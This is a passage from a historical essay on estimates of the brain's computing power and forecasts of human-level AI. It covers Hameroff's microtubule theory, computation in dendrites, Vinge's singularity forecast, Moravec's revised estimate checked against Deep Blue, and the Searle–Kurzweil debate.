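In a note to the 2003 electronic edition of his book, Hameroff wrote that several years after publishing it he had become convinced that ordinary information processing could not explain consciousness, even inside microtubules. He then read Penrose's *The Emperor's New Mind*, and the two developed a quantum theory together. His argument thus changed from a claim about the amount of hardware needed to an objection, like Penrose's, that no amount of computing power could answer.

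The theory depends on superposition, in which a quantum system is in a combination of several states at once. Quantum computers use such combinations in their calculations. Hameroff, Nip and colleagues (2002), in *Conduction pathways in microtubules, biological quantum computation, and consciousness*, suggested that a protein's shape depends on quantum events, so that tubulin units might act as quantum bits. But contact with the surroundings quickly destroys a superposition, a process called decoherence. The brain is warm and wet, whereas engineers usually protect quantum computers by isolating them and often by cooling them to near absolute zero.

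In 2000 the physicist Max Tegmark calculated how long a superposition in a microtubule could last. He got about 10⁻¹³ seconds, far too short to affect a neuron, which takes at least a millisecond to act. Scott Hagan, Hameroff and Jack Tuszynski replied in 2002 that he had assumed much larger displacements than their theory required. Their own calculation gave 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ seconds. They added that ordered water and a layer of charged particles around the microtubule might shield it and extend this to tens of milliseconds.

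The theory needs about 25 milliseconds. Without the shielding, even the times Hagan, Hameroff and Tuszynski calculated are 250 to 2,500 times too short, so their reply depends on an effect that nobody had measured in a living neuron. Mapping Ignorance's *On the quantum theory of consciousness* describes later findings by Jeffrey Reimers and colleagues that the motion of electrons in tubulin lasts between 10 femtoseconds and 30 picoseconds. Even the longest of these times is about 800 million times too short. Hameroff and Penrose still defended the theory in *Consciousness in the universe* (2014).

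More recent experiments have somewhat encouraged its supporters. In 2024 Michael Wiest and colleagues at Wellesley College gave rats a drug that stabilises microtubules, and found that they took about a minute longer to lose consciousness under an anaesthetic. In a 2025 review, Wiest argued that results like this support a quantum explanation of consciousness. The rat experiment is evidence that anaesthetics may act partly on microtubules. But microtubules also carry supplies to synapses, so the drug could have affected the rats without involving quantum physics or any kind of computing. Neither the experiment nor the review supports the claim that a neuron performs 10¹⁶ operations a second.

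### What dendrites add

The evidence for computing in dendrites, the branches through which a neuron receives its signals, is much better. In early neural networks, a neuron simply added up its inputs and fired if the total was high enough. But in real dendrites, nearby synapses that are active together can set off a local electrical pulse in one branch, so the effect of a signal depends on where it arrives and what else is arriving there.

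In 2020 Albert Gidon, Matthew Larkum and colleagues reported that some dendrites in brain tissue surgeons had removed from patients responded most strongly to a moderate input and more weakly to a larger one. Such a dendrite could, in principle, detect that exactly one of two inputs is active, the task that the network in Papert's example had learned so slowly.

David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London measured the complexity of a whole neuron in 2021. They took a detailed computer model of a large neuron from a rat's cortex and trained artificial neural networks to predict from its inputs, to the nearest millisecond, when it would fire. A network needed five to eight layers to do this well. When they removed from the model one type of receptor, which produces many of the local pulses in the dendrites, one hidden layer was enough. The networks imitated a model rather than a living cell,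 and the model left out the slow chemical changes involved in learning. Still, a cortical neuron evidently does more computation than one unit of an artificial network.

How much more is harder to say. Carlsmith estimated that a network like theirs uses about ten million operations for each millisecond of the neuron's activity, or 10¹⁰ a second. Multiplied by 100 billion neurons, that is 10²¹ FLOP/s, a thousand times Schwartz's figure. But the number of operations in a network that succeeds is only an upper limit, since a better design might use fewer. In 2023 Aaron Spieler and colleagues designed an artificial neuron that had a form of memory built in, and it matched the same detailed model with fewer than 10,000 adjustable numbers. If each number takes part in about two operations every millisecond, the cost is 20 million operations a second:

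2 × 10⁷ operations per neuron per second × 10¹¹ neurons = 2 × 10¹⁸ operations per second

This is only twice Schwartz's estimate, so his allowance for synapses was large enough to cover dendrites too. A neuron with more synapses than the modelled one would take more computation to imitate, but hardly thousands of times more.

Two studies published in 2025 are consistent with this. William Wright, Nathan Hedrick and Takaki Komiyama watched synapses in mice learning a movement, and found that different parts of the same neuron's dendrites followed different rules for strengthening them. A simulation that includes learning therefore needs more than one rule per neuron, which adds to the arithmetic but doesn't multiply it by billions. Spyridon Chavlis and Panayiota Poirazi built artificial networks whose connections imitated the branching of dendrites. On several image-recognition tasks, these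 networks did as well as ordinary ones or better, with far fewer adjustable numbers. Dendrites may therefore save computation in a way that engineers can copy.

The evidence on dendrites is therefore a good reason to reject estimates of the brain's computing power that treat each neuron as a simple switch. It supports a figure near Schwartz's for copying the brain neuron by neuron, but does little to weaken Moravec's estimate, since he was not trying to imitate neurons. No comparable evidence supports the further factor of 100,000 or more that Hameroff's microtubules would require.

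### The workshop at Thinking Machines

In August 1992, Thinking Machines Corporation, the maker of the Connection Machine, hosted a workshop called "How We Will Build a Machine that Thinks", where researchers discussed these questions. Vinge described the discussion in one paragraph of *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), citing a personal communication from Kurt Thearling. A revised version, *The Singularity* (1993), dates the workshop to 24–26 August. Vinge did not say how many people took part or how they arrived at their figures.

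The participants generally agreed that a mind could exist in something other than a living brain, and that algorithms are essential to minds. They disagreed about how far computer hardware was from matching the brain, and Vinge reported three opinions. Some thought the largest computers of 1992 were within three orders of magnitude of the brain's power. Most accepted Moravec's view that hardware parity was ten to forty years away. Others suspected that single neurons were much more powerful than people generally believed, in which case computers might be as much as ten orders of magnitude short.

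For this last opinion, Vinge's original essay cites a 1989 paper by Conrad and colleagues, *Towards an Artificial Brain*, and Rasmussen's 1990 simulation of microtubules, as published in a 1991 book. An edited version omits both references, so its readers cannot tell that the largest gap came from research on molecular computing.

The formula t = T × log₂(B/M) turns these gaps into dates. Three orders of magnitude are about 10 doublings, and ten orders are about 33. Counting from August 1992:

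| Gap in 1992 | Doubling every 12 months | Every 18 months | Every 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three orders of magnitude | 2002 | 2007 | 2012 |
| Ten orders of magnitude | 2025 | 2042 | 2059 |

All three dates for the smaller gap fall between 2002 and 2032, Moravec's range of ten to forty years, so the people who believed in that gap did not really disagree with the majority. They may only have been thinking of different machines. If the fastest computers of 1992 did about 10¹⁰ operations a second, a gap of three orders of magnitude puts the brain at 10¹³, which is Moravec's estimate in *Mind Children*. His later dates were for a computer that an ordinary laboratory could afford.

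A gap of ten orders of magnitude between the brain and the fastest computers puts the brain at 10²⁰ operations per second. Schwartz's estimate of 10¹⁸, from synapses alone, was already eight orders above those computers, so the larger gap did not require each neuron to be ten billion times as powerful as people had thought. Neurons had to be only a hundred times as powerful to get from his estimate to 10²⁰, but ten million times as powerful to get there from Moravec's.

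The next table applies the same reasoning to each account of a neuron. It assumes 100 billion neurons, except for Hameroff's 1987 figure, which uses the 40 billion he took from Moravec. The dates assume that the fastest computer ran at 10¹⁰ operations per second in 1992 and that this speed doubles every 18 months.

| Account of the neuron | Operations per neuron per second | Operations per second, whole brain | Hardware parity |
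|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, retina estimate | 10² | 10¹³ | 2007 |
| Schwartz, synapses | 10⁷ | 10¹⁸ | 2032 |
| Spieler and colleagues, compact model | 2 × 10⁷ | 2 × 10¹⁸ | 2034 |
| Beniaguev and colleagues, layered network | 10¹⁰ | 10²¹ | 2047 |
| Hameroff, 1987 | 2.5 × 10¹² | 10²³ | 2057 |
| Hameroff, 1990s | 10¹⁶ | 10²⁷ | 2077 |

Even Hameroff's highest figure, which is 100 trillion times Moravec's, delays parity by only 70 years. That delay would matter little to someone who was sure that computers would keep improving at the same rate, but Vinge was not sure they would.

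### Vinge's forecast

Vinge presented his essay at Vision-21, a symposium that NASA's Lewis Research Center and the Ohio Aerospace Institute held on 30 and 31 March 1993. Moravec was also a main speaker. Vinge had first written about the singularity ten years earlier, in a short piece for *Omni* magazine. In the essay, he predicted that people would have the means to create greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years. He based this largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware, for which he cited *Mind Children*.

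Vinge knew that such predictions had a poor record. The mathematician I. J. Good had written in the 1960s that an "ultraintelligent machine" would more likely than not be built in the twentieth century. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out to Vinge that AI enthusiasts had been making claims like his for thirty years. Vinge gave specific years, 2005 to 2030, so that nobody could keep postponing the date.

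Vinge expected thinking machines to appear only on hardware much more powerful than the brain, because he thought writing the software would be "a tricky process, involving lots of false starts and experimentation". In a panel discussion at the symposium, recorded in NASA's *Vision-21* (1993), the moderator, Geoffrey Landis, asked how anyone could design a program more intelligent than its designer. Vinge answered that nobody could if designing a thing meant understanding it fully. But he said programmers were already beginning to let their tools generate partial solutions, keep the ones that worked and build on them. A program made this way might be beyond its makers' understanding, as children are beyond their parents'.

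Trial and error needs spare computing power, because each attempt has to run before anyone can judge it. If a learning machine needed the twenty years that Waltz allowed for, one failed attempt on a computer as fast as a brain could take half a researcher's career. A computer a hundred times as fast would finish in about ten weeks. Moravec gave the panel a smaller example. In the 1970s, he and others wrote vision programs by hand, with a few settings to adjust at the end. By 1993 their computers were about a hundred times as fast, and the best programs had several thousand settings, which another program adjusted by testing the results. He said the newer programs worked much better. His example supports Vinge's view that surplus power makes software easier to find, although better ideas about learning had also appeared by then.

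Vinge's one exception was a human-equivalent mind running slowly on a weaker computer. He referred to his novella *True Names* (1981), in which a mysterious figure who communicates only by delayed messages turns out to be a program that cannot think at human speed. The panel disagreed, as Dennett and Searle had, about how much speed matters to intelligence. Moravec thought that a mind like ours but faster would be smarter, because it could solve larger problems in the time available. Landis replied that relativity would still have been an impressive achievement if Einstein had needed fifty years to discover it. Vinge called the slow mind far-fetched because researchers would need many attempts to get the software working, and would be unlikely to choose a computer that made each attempt take longer.

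Vinge's requirement for surplus hardware does not fit easily with his dates. The majority at the workshop believed that computers would match the brain's power between 2002 and 2032. If a thinking machine needed a hundred times that power, and computers doubled in speed every 18 months, it would arrive between about 2012 and 2042. Much of that period lies after 2030, so Vinge could be so confident about 2030 only if he expected computers to match the brain fairly early or expected greater-than-human intelligence to come about in some other way.

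Vinge also thought that large computer networks might "wake up", that people might become superhumanly intelligent by connecting closely with computers, or that biologists might improve the human brain. He considered the partnership of people and computers a much easier route than AI, because evolution had already solved the hardest problems in building the human half. He claimed that someone with a PhD and a good workstation could probably already get top marks in any written intelligence test. This route needs better computers, but not ones as powerful as a brain. The hardware argument therefore applies to only part of Vinge's forecast, and the date when computers match the brain's power cannot by itself confirm or refute the forecast.

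Moravec's dates were later than Vinge's, even though Vinge relied on Moravec's hardware estimates. According to the notes of Moravec's workshop at the symposium, computers and robots would become more intelligent than people between 2030 and 2050. The two forecasts overlap only in 2030. Because Moravec was thinking of robots, he could not count a person with a workstation as an early success.

### Signs that the singularity would not come

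Vinge also tried to imagine how the world would look if a singularity were never going to happen. He thought it might never happen if neurons were as powerful as Conrad's and Rasmussen's work suggested, or if Penrose or Searle was right. He called Penrose's and Searle's arguments "widely respected", though he recommended a reprint of Searle's paper because it came with "an excellent critique".

In that world, improvements in computer hardware would begin to level off in the early 2000s, because chips would become too complicated for people to design and nobody would be able to automate the work. Engineers would have some very powerful computers but no way of making them much better. Digital signal processing, the technology behind digital sound and pictures, might be so good that its output seemed continuous, but nothing would ever wake up. People would probably regard the period as a golden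 age, but it would also be the end of progress. Vinge compared it with the future that the biologist Gunther Stent had predicted in *The Coming of the Golden Age* (1969). Stent himself had written that greater-than-human intelligence, if developed, would upset his prediction.

This explains why a gap of ten orders of magnitude worried Vinge more than the formula alone would justify. In the formula, the doubling time T is constant. Vinge thought that hardware could keep improving only if machines took over more and more of the design work, so progress might stop before computers were good enough to do that work. If computers had doubled in speed every 18 months from August 1992 until the end of 2004 and then stopped improving, they would have become about 300 times as fast. A thousandfold gap would have shrunk to a factor of about three, which a larger budget could cover, but a gap of ten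 orders of magnitude would still be a factor of about 30 million.

The weak point is the link between designing chips and having a mind. Vinge noted that computer-aided design already spared engineers most of the routine work, and those programs were not conscious. Searle's argument sets no limit on what programs can do, so it gives no reason to expect them to stop improving. Even if Searle was right, machines could therefore design better machines at an ever faster rate without being "awake". Penrose's argument would be a better reason to expect a halt, but only if designing chips required the kind of insight he believed no program could have.

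Vinge expected that if the singularity was coming, automation would replace people in increasingly high-level jobs until there was true technological unemployment, and new ideas would spread faster. When he began writing, he could easily think of ideas that would take decades to become familiar. By 1993 he thought it took about eighteen months, though he admitted he might just be losing his imagination as he got older.

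Most of these signs are hard to use. Impressive digital technology would appear in either case, and nobody has an agreed measure of how fast ideas spread. People can precisely measure only the growth of computing power, and even that can be ambiguous. Improvement in single processors slowed in 2004, almost exactly when Vinge had said to look for a levelling off, but the total power of computers kept growing. Vinge returned to the subject in a 2007 talk for the Long Now Foundation, "What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen?", which is listed in *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*.

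## 1997–2002: Deep Blue, Moravec's revised estimate and the replies

In May 1997, IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) used the result to check a new estimate of the brain's computing power, and predicted that cheap computers would have that much power in the 2020s. An online journal published the article with comments from other researchers and his replies. Some commenters disputed his figures, while others doubted that computing power was what AI lacked.

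### The revised estimate

Moravec again started from the retina. Each of its million or so outgoing nerve fibres signals an edge or a movement in one small patch of the image. A computer vision program needs about 100 instructions to make one such detection, and the retina handles about ten images a second:

1,000,000 detections × 100 instructions × 10 images per second = 10⁹ instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS

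He took the brain, at 1,500 cubic centimetres, to be about 100,000 times as large as the retina:

1,000 MIPS × 100,000 = 100 million MIPS

This is 10¹⁴ instructions per second, ten times the figure in *Mind Children*, because Moravec now scaled up by volume instead of by number of neurons. He argued that evolution can as easily produce one large neuron as two of half the size, using the same material and energy. He therefore expected brains to maximise useful computation per cubic centimetre rather than per neuron.

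The argument for using volume is sensible, but Moravec seems to have got the retina's volume wrong. He described the retina as less than a centimetre square and half a millimetre thick. His brain-to-retina ratio of 100,000 requires an area of only 0.3 square centimetres, whereas an adult retina covers about 11. At half a millimetre thick, its volume is 0.55 cubic centimetres, and the brain is only about 2,700 times as large. That reduces the estimate to 2.7 million MIPS, so the new method should have lowered his 1988 figure instead of raising it.

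Moravec had better evidence about vision than he'd had in the 1970s. Programs could follow a white line with 1 MIPS, more complex grey patches with 10 and a road with 100. He thought 1,000 MIPS would give a robot a rough three-dimensional sense of its surroundings, and 10,000 would let it find objects in a cluttered scene. Researchers had no 10,000-MIPS computers, but their programs had found such objects in about an hour at 10 MIPS. This was the kind of slow demonstration McCarthy had asked for in 1976. The evidence still covered only vision, and only tasks needing up to 10,000 MIPS, a ten-thousandth of Moravec's figure for the brain.

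### Why the date was in the 2020s

Moravec wrote that the largest supercomputers of 1998 could already do a few million MIPS, and that their successors ten years later would be more than powerful enough to match a brain. He didn't expect anyone to use them for human-level AI, because a supercomputer cost tens of millions of dollars, its owners needed it for scientific calculations that nothing else could do, and plenty of people could already do human work. He therefore expected human-level machines to arrive when the necessary computer cost about $1,000.

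David Villa, one of the commenters, thought $20 million would be well spent on proving Penrose wrong. He added that a machine slightly more intelligent than people could help design better and cheaper ones. Moravec answered that such a project would cost hundreds of millions, and nobody with that much money saw a need for it. He argued that computing power grows only in proportion to spending but exponentially with time, so he was happy to work patiently towards AI "around 2020".

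Moravec also expected computers to learn most of what they knew. He suggested that manufacturers might train robots on supercomputers with 1,000 times the power of a robot's own computer, then copy the results into every robot they sold. This need not push back the date he forecast. If a robot's computer costs $1,000, one with 1,000 times the power costs about $1 million at the same prices, which a manufacturer could afford.

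The forecast depended on computers continuing to improve. In 1996 newspapers and scientific magazines had warned that progress in electronics might end within a decade, because chips were getting too hot and their parts too small. Moravec pointed out that engineers had published similar warnings in the mid-1970s, just before progress sped up. He was right that manufacturers would find ways to make the parts much smaller, but the concern about heat was justified. Heat was a major reason single processors stopped getting faster at the old rate in 2004.

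### Deep Blue as a check on the estimate

Deep Blue had 256 special-purpose chess chips and examined 200 million positions a second. Chess programs on ordinary computers needed about 16,000 instructions for each position, so an ordinary computer would have needed the following speed to keep up:

200 million positions × 16,000 instructions = 3.2 × 10¹² instructions per second, or about 3 million MIPS

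When playing chess, Deep Blue had roughly 1/30 of the computing power Moravec estimated for the brain. For anything else, it was a computer of about 1,000 MIPS. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov's brain was only 1/30 efficient at chess, because chess is a strange problem for a human brain. Since the two players were almost equally good, he concluded that the match supported his estimate.

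The support is very weak, because nobody had measured Kasparov's efficiency. If the estimate for the brain had been a billion MIPS, Moravec could have suggested an efficiency of 1/300 instead. The calculation also assumes that good chess requires a fixed amount of computing. In 2009 Pocket Fritz 4, a program running on a mobile phone, won a tournament in Buenos Aires with nine wins and a draw. It examined fewer than 20,000 positions a second, a ten-thousandth of Deep Blue's rate. At 16,000 instructions per position, that is 320 MIPS, and Moravec's factor of 30 would put the human brain at about 10,000 MIPS. The phone could play so well because programmers had found better ways to choose which moves to examine.

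The longer history of computer chess is better evidence. Between 1956 and 1997, the best programs improved from a rating of 800, which Moravec compared to an infant's, to over 2700, while the number of move sequences they could examine grew ten-millionfold. Moravec acknowledged that they also needed a few good ideas, stored openings and endings, and careful tuning. But he thought chess had advanced so steadily because computer companies, attracted by the publicity, kept lending chess programmers their largest machines, help that most other AI researchers did not get.

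### Thirty years at 1 MIPS

Many experienced AI researchers thought human-level machines were centuries away, because in fifty years computers had barely matched insects. Moravec replied that AI had made no steady progress for thirty of those years because its computers had not improved. Between 1960 and 1990, computers in general became 100,000 times as powerful, but a typical AI program still ran at about 1 MIPS because researchers bought cheaper computers as prices fell.

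| Period | Typical AI computer | Approximate price | Approximate speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960s | PDP-6 | A few million dollars | Just under 1 MIPS |
| 1970s | PDP-10 | $1 million | Just under 1 MIPS |
| Early 1980s | VAX | $100,000 | 1 MIPS |
| Mid-1980s | Sun-3 workstation | $10,000 | 1 MIPS |
| 1990 | Low-end personal computer | $1,000 | 1 MIPS |

Funding had fallen after the early 1960s, and when it recovered somewhat in the 1980s, many more research groups had to share it. Moravec also blamed a "lingering opinion", held by McCarthy, that the early machines should have been powerful enough. By 1990 computers were cheap enough that researchers had no reason to buy cheaper ones, so they began to benefit from better hardware. The power available to a single AI program reached 30 MIPS by 1994 and 500 MIPS by 1998.

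Moravec credited this increase with several successes. When computers had 10 MIPS, programs that read printed text relied on hand-made detectors for parts of letters. Above 100 MIPS, programs could learn unusual typefaces from examples. In 1996 a program called EQP proved an algebra conjecture that mathematicians had failed to prove for sixty years. It ran for five weeks on a 50-MIPS computer, so a 1-MIPS computer with enough memory would have needed almost five years. Few researchers would have let a program run that long without knowing whether it would finish.

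The stall is also a problem for the hardware argument. Moore's law held throughout those thirty years, yet the computers that AI researchers used hardly improved, so forecasters have to predict budgets as well as chips. The stall also doesn't explain everything that happened in the period. As Papert had pointed out, neural-network researchers made progress in the 1980s without faster machines.

### Fewer researchers with bigger computers

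Hanson asked whether the speed of AI progress depended on the typical researcher's computer or on the largest computer any researcher had. If it depended on the typical computer, funders could speed up AI by dismissing most researchers and buying supercomputers for the rest. Moravec answered that giving the equipment of 99% of AI laboratories to the other 1% would increase their computing power a hundredfold, an advantage of about seven years, but that the political consequences would probably cut funding by 90%. Hanson pointed out that by Moravec's reasoning the plan would still be worthwhile, because a tenth of the money divided among a hundredth of the researchers would give each of them ten times as much.

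Moravec then worked out the model in which ten researchers would have powerful enough computers by year 14. He started with 1,000 researchers, each costing $100,000 a year and using a computer that cost the same. The last column of the table, which is not part of his model, shows how much work the researchers could do before the hardware was ready.

| Researchers | Computing power for each | Hardware ready | Total years of work |
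|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1× | Year 20 | 20,000 |
| 500 | 2× | Year 19 | 9,500 |
| 125 | 8× | Year 17 | 2,125 |
| 10 | 100× | Year 14 | 140 |

The smallest team gets its hardware six years earlier but has less than 1% as much working time to discover how to use it. Moravec thought this was far too little, because many discoveries depend on luck and therefore on the number of people trying.

Hanson replied that the model was incomplete because it left out how many attempts the discoveries would take, and how the rate of successful attempts depended on the number of researchers and on their computers. He noted that if large teams were as efficient as small ones, the best plan would be to stop all research now and hire millions of researchers on the day the hardware became cheap enough. Moravec clearly did not believe this, so he must have thought that some discoveries take years of experience,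 however much computing power people have at the end. But his forecast included no estimate of how long those discoveries would take.

Hanson also asked whether faster hardware would help a machine acquire the terabytes of knowledge that Moravec thought human intuition required. Moravec did not answer directly, but admitted that larger systems would need much more experimentation and data gathering than anyone had yet managed. He hoped a commercial robot industry would pay for this.

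Moravec also assumed that the necessary trial and error was feasible, because evolution had produced human intelligence in no more than about 10¹⁸ "survival experiments". That many trials may not be practical. A million computers, each testing a thousand designs a second, would take about 30 years to run them, and a test of whether an animal survives can last its whole life. Moravec hoped that engineers had already covered much of the same ground and could do the rest with far fewer attempts than evolution.

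### Whether the retina is typical of the brain

Sandberg doubted that the retina was a good yardstick. It is a thin sheet made of a few highly refined circuits that repeat across its surface, whereas the cortex is a dense three-dimensional network and may do much more computing. He also thought Moravec had made a mistake in scaling up. By Sandberg's count, the brain has 10¹¹ to 10¹² neurons, only 1,000 to 10,000 times as many as the retina. He concluded that the figure of 100 million MIPS might be ten to a hundred times too small, but his ratio implies the opposite:

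1,000 MIPS × 1,000 to 10,000 = 1 million to 10 million MIPS

If the brain is equivalent to fewer retinas, it needs less computing power, so Moravec's figure would be ten to a hundred times too large. Moravec did not point this out in his reply and only defended using volume. Sandberg's other estimate, 10¹⁶ events per second in the cortex, does make Moravec's figure a hundred times too small if each event takes one instruction, but that estimate is not based on the retina.

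Moravec admitted that the retina was not typical of the brain, but could not say whether this made his estimate too high or too low. The retina has to be thin and transparent, and vision is so important that evolution may have packed an unusual amount of computing into it. If so, the rest of the brain does less computing for its size, and the estimate is too high. But the need for transparency may also have prevented better designs that are possible elsewhere in the brain, which would make the estimate too low.

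Bostrom thought the estimate was more likely to be too high, because edge detection is a simple task that evolution has probably optimised more thoroughly than abstract thought. In a 2005 postscript, he reported that an estimate based on the early stages of hearing also came to 10¹⁴ operations per second. The agreement makes it less likely that the retina is unusual, but both estimates come from well-understood sensory processes, so it is weak evidence about the parts of the brain that plan or use language.

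Another commenter, Paul Hughes, argued that microtubules might raise the computing power required at least a hundredfold. Moravec replied that he had compared a program with the output of the whole retina, so his estimate already included anything that happens inside its neurons. This is a good answer unless the retina does something nobody has noticed, or microtubules compute in other parts of the brain but not in the retina.

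### Bostrom's and Kurzweil's estimates

Bostrom got the higher of his two estimates by counting signals at synapses:

10¹¹ neurons × 5,000 synapses × 100 signals per second × 5 bits = 2.5 × 10¹⁷ bits per second

He gave this as 10¹⁷ operations per second, treating each bit as one operation.

Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and the author of *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), made a similar calculation in Partisan Review (2000). He assumed 100 billion neurons with 1,000 connections each, and 200 calculations per second at every connection:

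10¹¹ × 1,000 × 200 = 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second

Kurzweil expected a $1,000 computer to reach this level by about 2020. By 2030 it would be as powerful as a thousand brains, and by 2050 as powerful as ten billion.

| Estimate | Brain, operations per second | Type of computer | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec | 10¹⁴ | Large supercomputer | By 2008 |
| Moravec | 10¹⁴ | $1,000 computer | 2020s |
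| Bostrom, lower | 10¹⁴ | Fastest supercomputer | 2004–2008 |
| Bostrom, higher | 10¹⁷ | Fastest supercomputer | 2015–2024 |
| Kurzweil | 2 × 10¹⁶ | $1,000 computer | About 2020 |

Kurzweil's figure for the brain is 200 times Moravec's, so computers would need almost eight more doublings in speed to reach it. His date is no later because he expected computers to improve faster. To get from the 500 MIPS that Moravec gave for 1998 to Kurzweil's figure in 2020, computers would have to double in speed about every ten and a half months. To reach Moravec's figure, they would have to double only every 15 months to get there in 2020, or every 22 months to get there in 2030.

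Kurzweil wrote that computing power was "necessary-but not sufficient" to recreate human intelligence. He expected the software to come from scanning the brain in detail and copying its methods. Bostrom had a similar plan, and his "wild guess" was that neuroscientists would know enough to carry it out by 2012. He thought they needed to find only a few learning rules and a suitable initial structure, because the cortex seems to organise much of itself. For example, when researchers redirected visual signals to the hearing area of newborn ferrets' brains, that area became sensitive to visual features. People who have been blind from an early age can also use the visual cortex to read Braille.

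These findings suggest that genes do not specify a separate design for every human skill, but they don't show how the cortex learns. One candidate is Hebbian learning, which strengthens the connection between neurons that are active together. Bostrom (1997) at first called it "perfectly scaleable", but in his revised paper he added that nobody had explained how it alone could produce everything people learn. He was right to expect machines to learn most of their abilities, but wrong to dismiss back-propagation, which he said did not work well for large networks. Developers later used it to train networks with billions of connections. In 2008 he clarified that he gave superintelligence, meaning an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, less than a 50% chance of arriving by 2033.

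### Searle against Kurzweil

Searle reviewed Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* in The New York Review of Books in April 1999. He accepted all of Kurzweil's predictions about computing power for the sake of argument, but said that this power would bring a conscious machine "not one bit closer". He saw no more reason to think that a computer simulation of a brain would be conscious than to think that a simulation of digestion could digest a pizza.

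Searle applied the same reasoning to Deep Blue in a chess version of his Chinese room. A man who does not know chess could win games by using a good enough rule book to exchange symbols, without knowing that they represent positions and moves. Searle concluded that Deep Blue did not understand chess either, and that Kasparov's real opponents were the engineers and programmers.

Searle distinguished two senses of "intelligence". In the psychological sense, it requires mental processes, so a pocket calculator has none. In the other sense, people call a machine intelligent because it gives them useful results, and in that sense he was willing to call Deep Blue more intelligent than Kasparov at chess. He disputed Kurzweil's claims about consciousness, including the claim that people could survive as software, but not the possibility of human-level AI.

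Moravec interpreted the same match differently. Kasparov had said that he sensed an "alien intelligence" in Deep Blue, although its builders denied that it had any. Moravec thought that engineers would always be the last to see a mind in a machine because they knew how it worked, and that a brain does not look intelligent under a microscope either. Searle believed that once we know a machine only manipulates symbols, its behaviour is no evidence of consciousness. We also know that brains work by physical processes, but Searle thought the cases were different because we already know that brains produce consciousness. That is a reason to be more confident that people are conscious than that computers are, but it does not show that a computer's behaviour is no evidence at all.

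In an exchange of letters in The New York Review of Books that May, Kurzweil complained that Searle had ignored his main thesis, that researchers would learn how to organise computing power by studying the brain. He said he meant a "functionally equivalent" copy of the brain, not a mere simulation, and pointed out that a well-designed artificial stomach really could digest a pizza. He also argued that a machine with no understanding of Chinese could not keep fooling a competent questioner.

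Searle replied that "functionally equivalent" could mean either that a machine behaves like a person or that it has the same conscious states. A pocket calculator gives the same answers as a person doing arithmetic, but it does not have the person's thoughts. Kurzweil's artificial stomach fits Searle's position, since it would have to break down food chemically, not just run a program. The two men still disagreed about whether a program alone could make a machine conscious, and neither had an experiment that could settle the question.

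In *Letter re. John Searle's review of Ray Kurzweil, April 8, 1999*, Moravec (1999) gave a fuller answer. He calculated that a person following the rules by hand might need 50,000 years to produce one second of intelligent conversation. (At one step a second, his own estimate for the brain implies about three million years.) He argued that the understanding would be in the changing pattern of symbols on the paper, not in the person. He also proposed that a machine able to attribute beliefs and feelings to others could attribute them to itself, and that this gives it an inner life.

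Searle and the philosopher Hilary Putnam had objected to views of this kind. They argued that if a mind exists wherever somebody can interpret a physical pattern as one, then the moving particles of a rock also count as a mind under a sufficiently complicated interpretation. Moravec accepted this consequence, and said only that such interpretations were too complicated for people to use. The consequence makes his theory much harder to believe. It also means that people need powerful computers to build minds they can talk to, but minds can exist without them.

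### From the date of the hardware to the software

*Are We Spiritual Machines?* (2002) collected the critics' essays, including a version of Searle's review, and Kurzweil's replies. None of the critics' main objections was that computers would be too slow. The biologist Michael Denton argued that living things differ too much from machines for the comparison to work, and Kurzweil answered that engineers could adopt the design principles of living things. The zoologist Thomas Ray, in *Kurzweil's Turing Fallacy*, criticised Kurzweil for ignoring the "unique nature of the digital medium".

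In Partisan Review's *The Ascendance of Science and Technology* (2002), Kurzweil recalled that when his book came out three years earlier, people had argued about whether computers would ever be powerful enough to emulate a brain. He thought that far fewer people doubted it by 2002, and that the remaining doubts were about software. He was not a neutral judge of how well his own forecast had been received. But Bill Joy, the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, had accepted similar hardware forecasts in 2000 and found them alarming, while the computer scientist Jaron Lanier objected that software was not improving nearly as fast.

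In 1998 Dan Clemmensen, a systems architect and one of Moravec's commenters, guessed that a $20 reprogrammable chip could do the work of one of Deep Blue's chess chips. Adding 256 of them to a desktop computer would cost less than $6,000 and provide the equivalent of 3 million MIPS for chess and other tasks. If so, he wrote, the hardware for human-level AI was already available, and the rest was "merely" a matter of programming. By Moravec's estimate, matching a brain would take about thirty such sets of chips, costing less than $180,000 in total. Moravec agreed that special hardware sometimes helps, but thought that ordinary processors usually catch up. Clemmensen also assumed that other kinds of thinking would suit such chips as well as chess does.

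Wlodzislaw Duch, who worked on computational intelligence at Nicholas Copernicus University in Poland, was surprised that Moravec put so much emphasis on speed. Japan's Fifth Generation project had promised machines that could make enormous numbers of logical inferences per second, and little had come of it. Duch thought intelligence required both speed and the right structure. Moravec answered that a mouse could not reach human intelligence even though its brain is only a thousand times smaller than ours, and AI researchers had been working with computers a hundred million times too weak. The mouse example supports the claim that size is necessary, at least for brains built like a mouse's. Bostrom noted that whales and dolphins have much larger cortices than people but apparently no abstract language, so size is not sufficient.

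Kurzweil compared the effort to reverse engineer the brain with the Human Genome Project, whose researchers had by then collected most of the raw data. But they had known from the start that they had to read about three billion letters of DNA, and could measure how many they read each year. Nobody had a comparable count of the discoveries needed to understand the brain's methods.

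## 1984–2011: What the press, the public and experts expected

Kurzweil believed that by 2002 few people still doubted that computer hardware would match the brain's power, but this was only his impression. Vinge had made a similar claim about public opinion in 1993, predicting that critics of machine sapience would get good press for a while. Book sales, reviews, newspaper archives and surveys can help check these claims.

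### Penrose in the press

Vinge had in mind Penrose's *The Emperor's New Mind*, which came out in the autumn of 1989 and "quickly jumped onto the best-seller list", according to Time's *Those Computers Are Dummies*. Penrose had been almost unknown outside mathematics and physics. He was so unaware of the book's earnings that he asked his editor whether they would cover a few thousand pounds for a new car. In 1990 the book won the Royal Society's science book prize, founded two years earlier. Publishers Weekly's *The Emperor's New Mind* (1991) gave the paperback's first printing as 75,000 copies, which indicates the publisher's hopes rather than actual sales.

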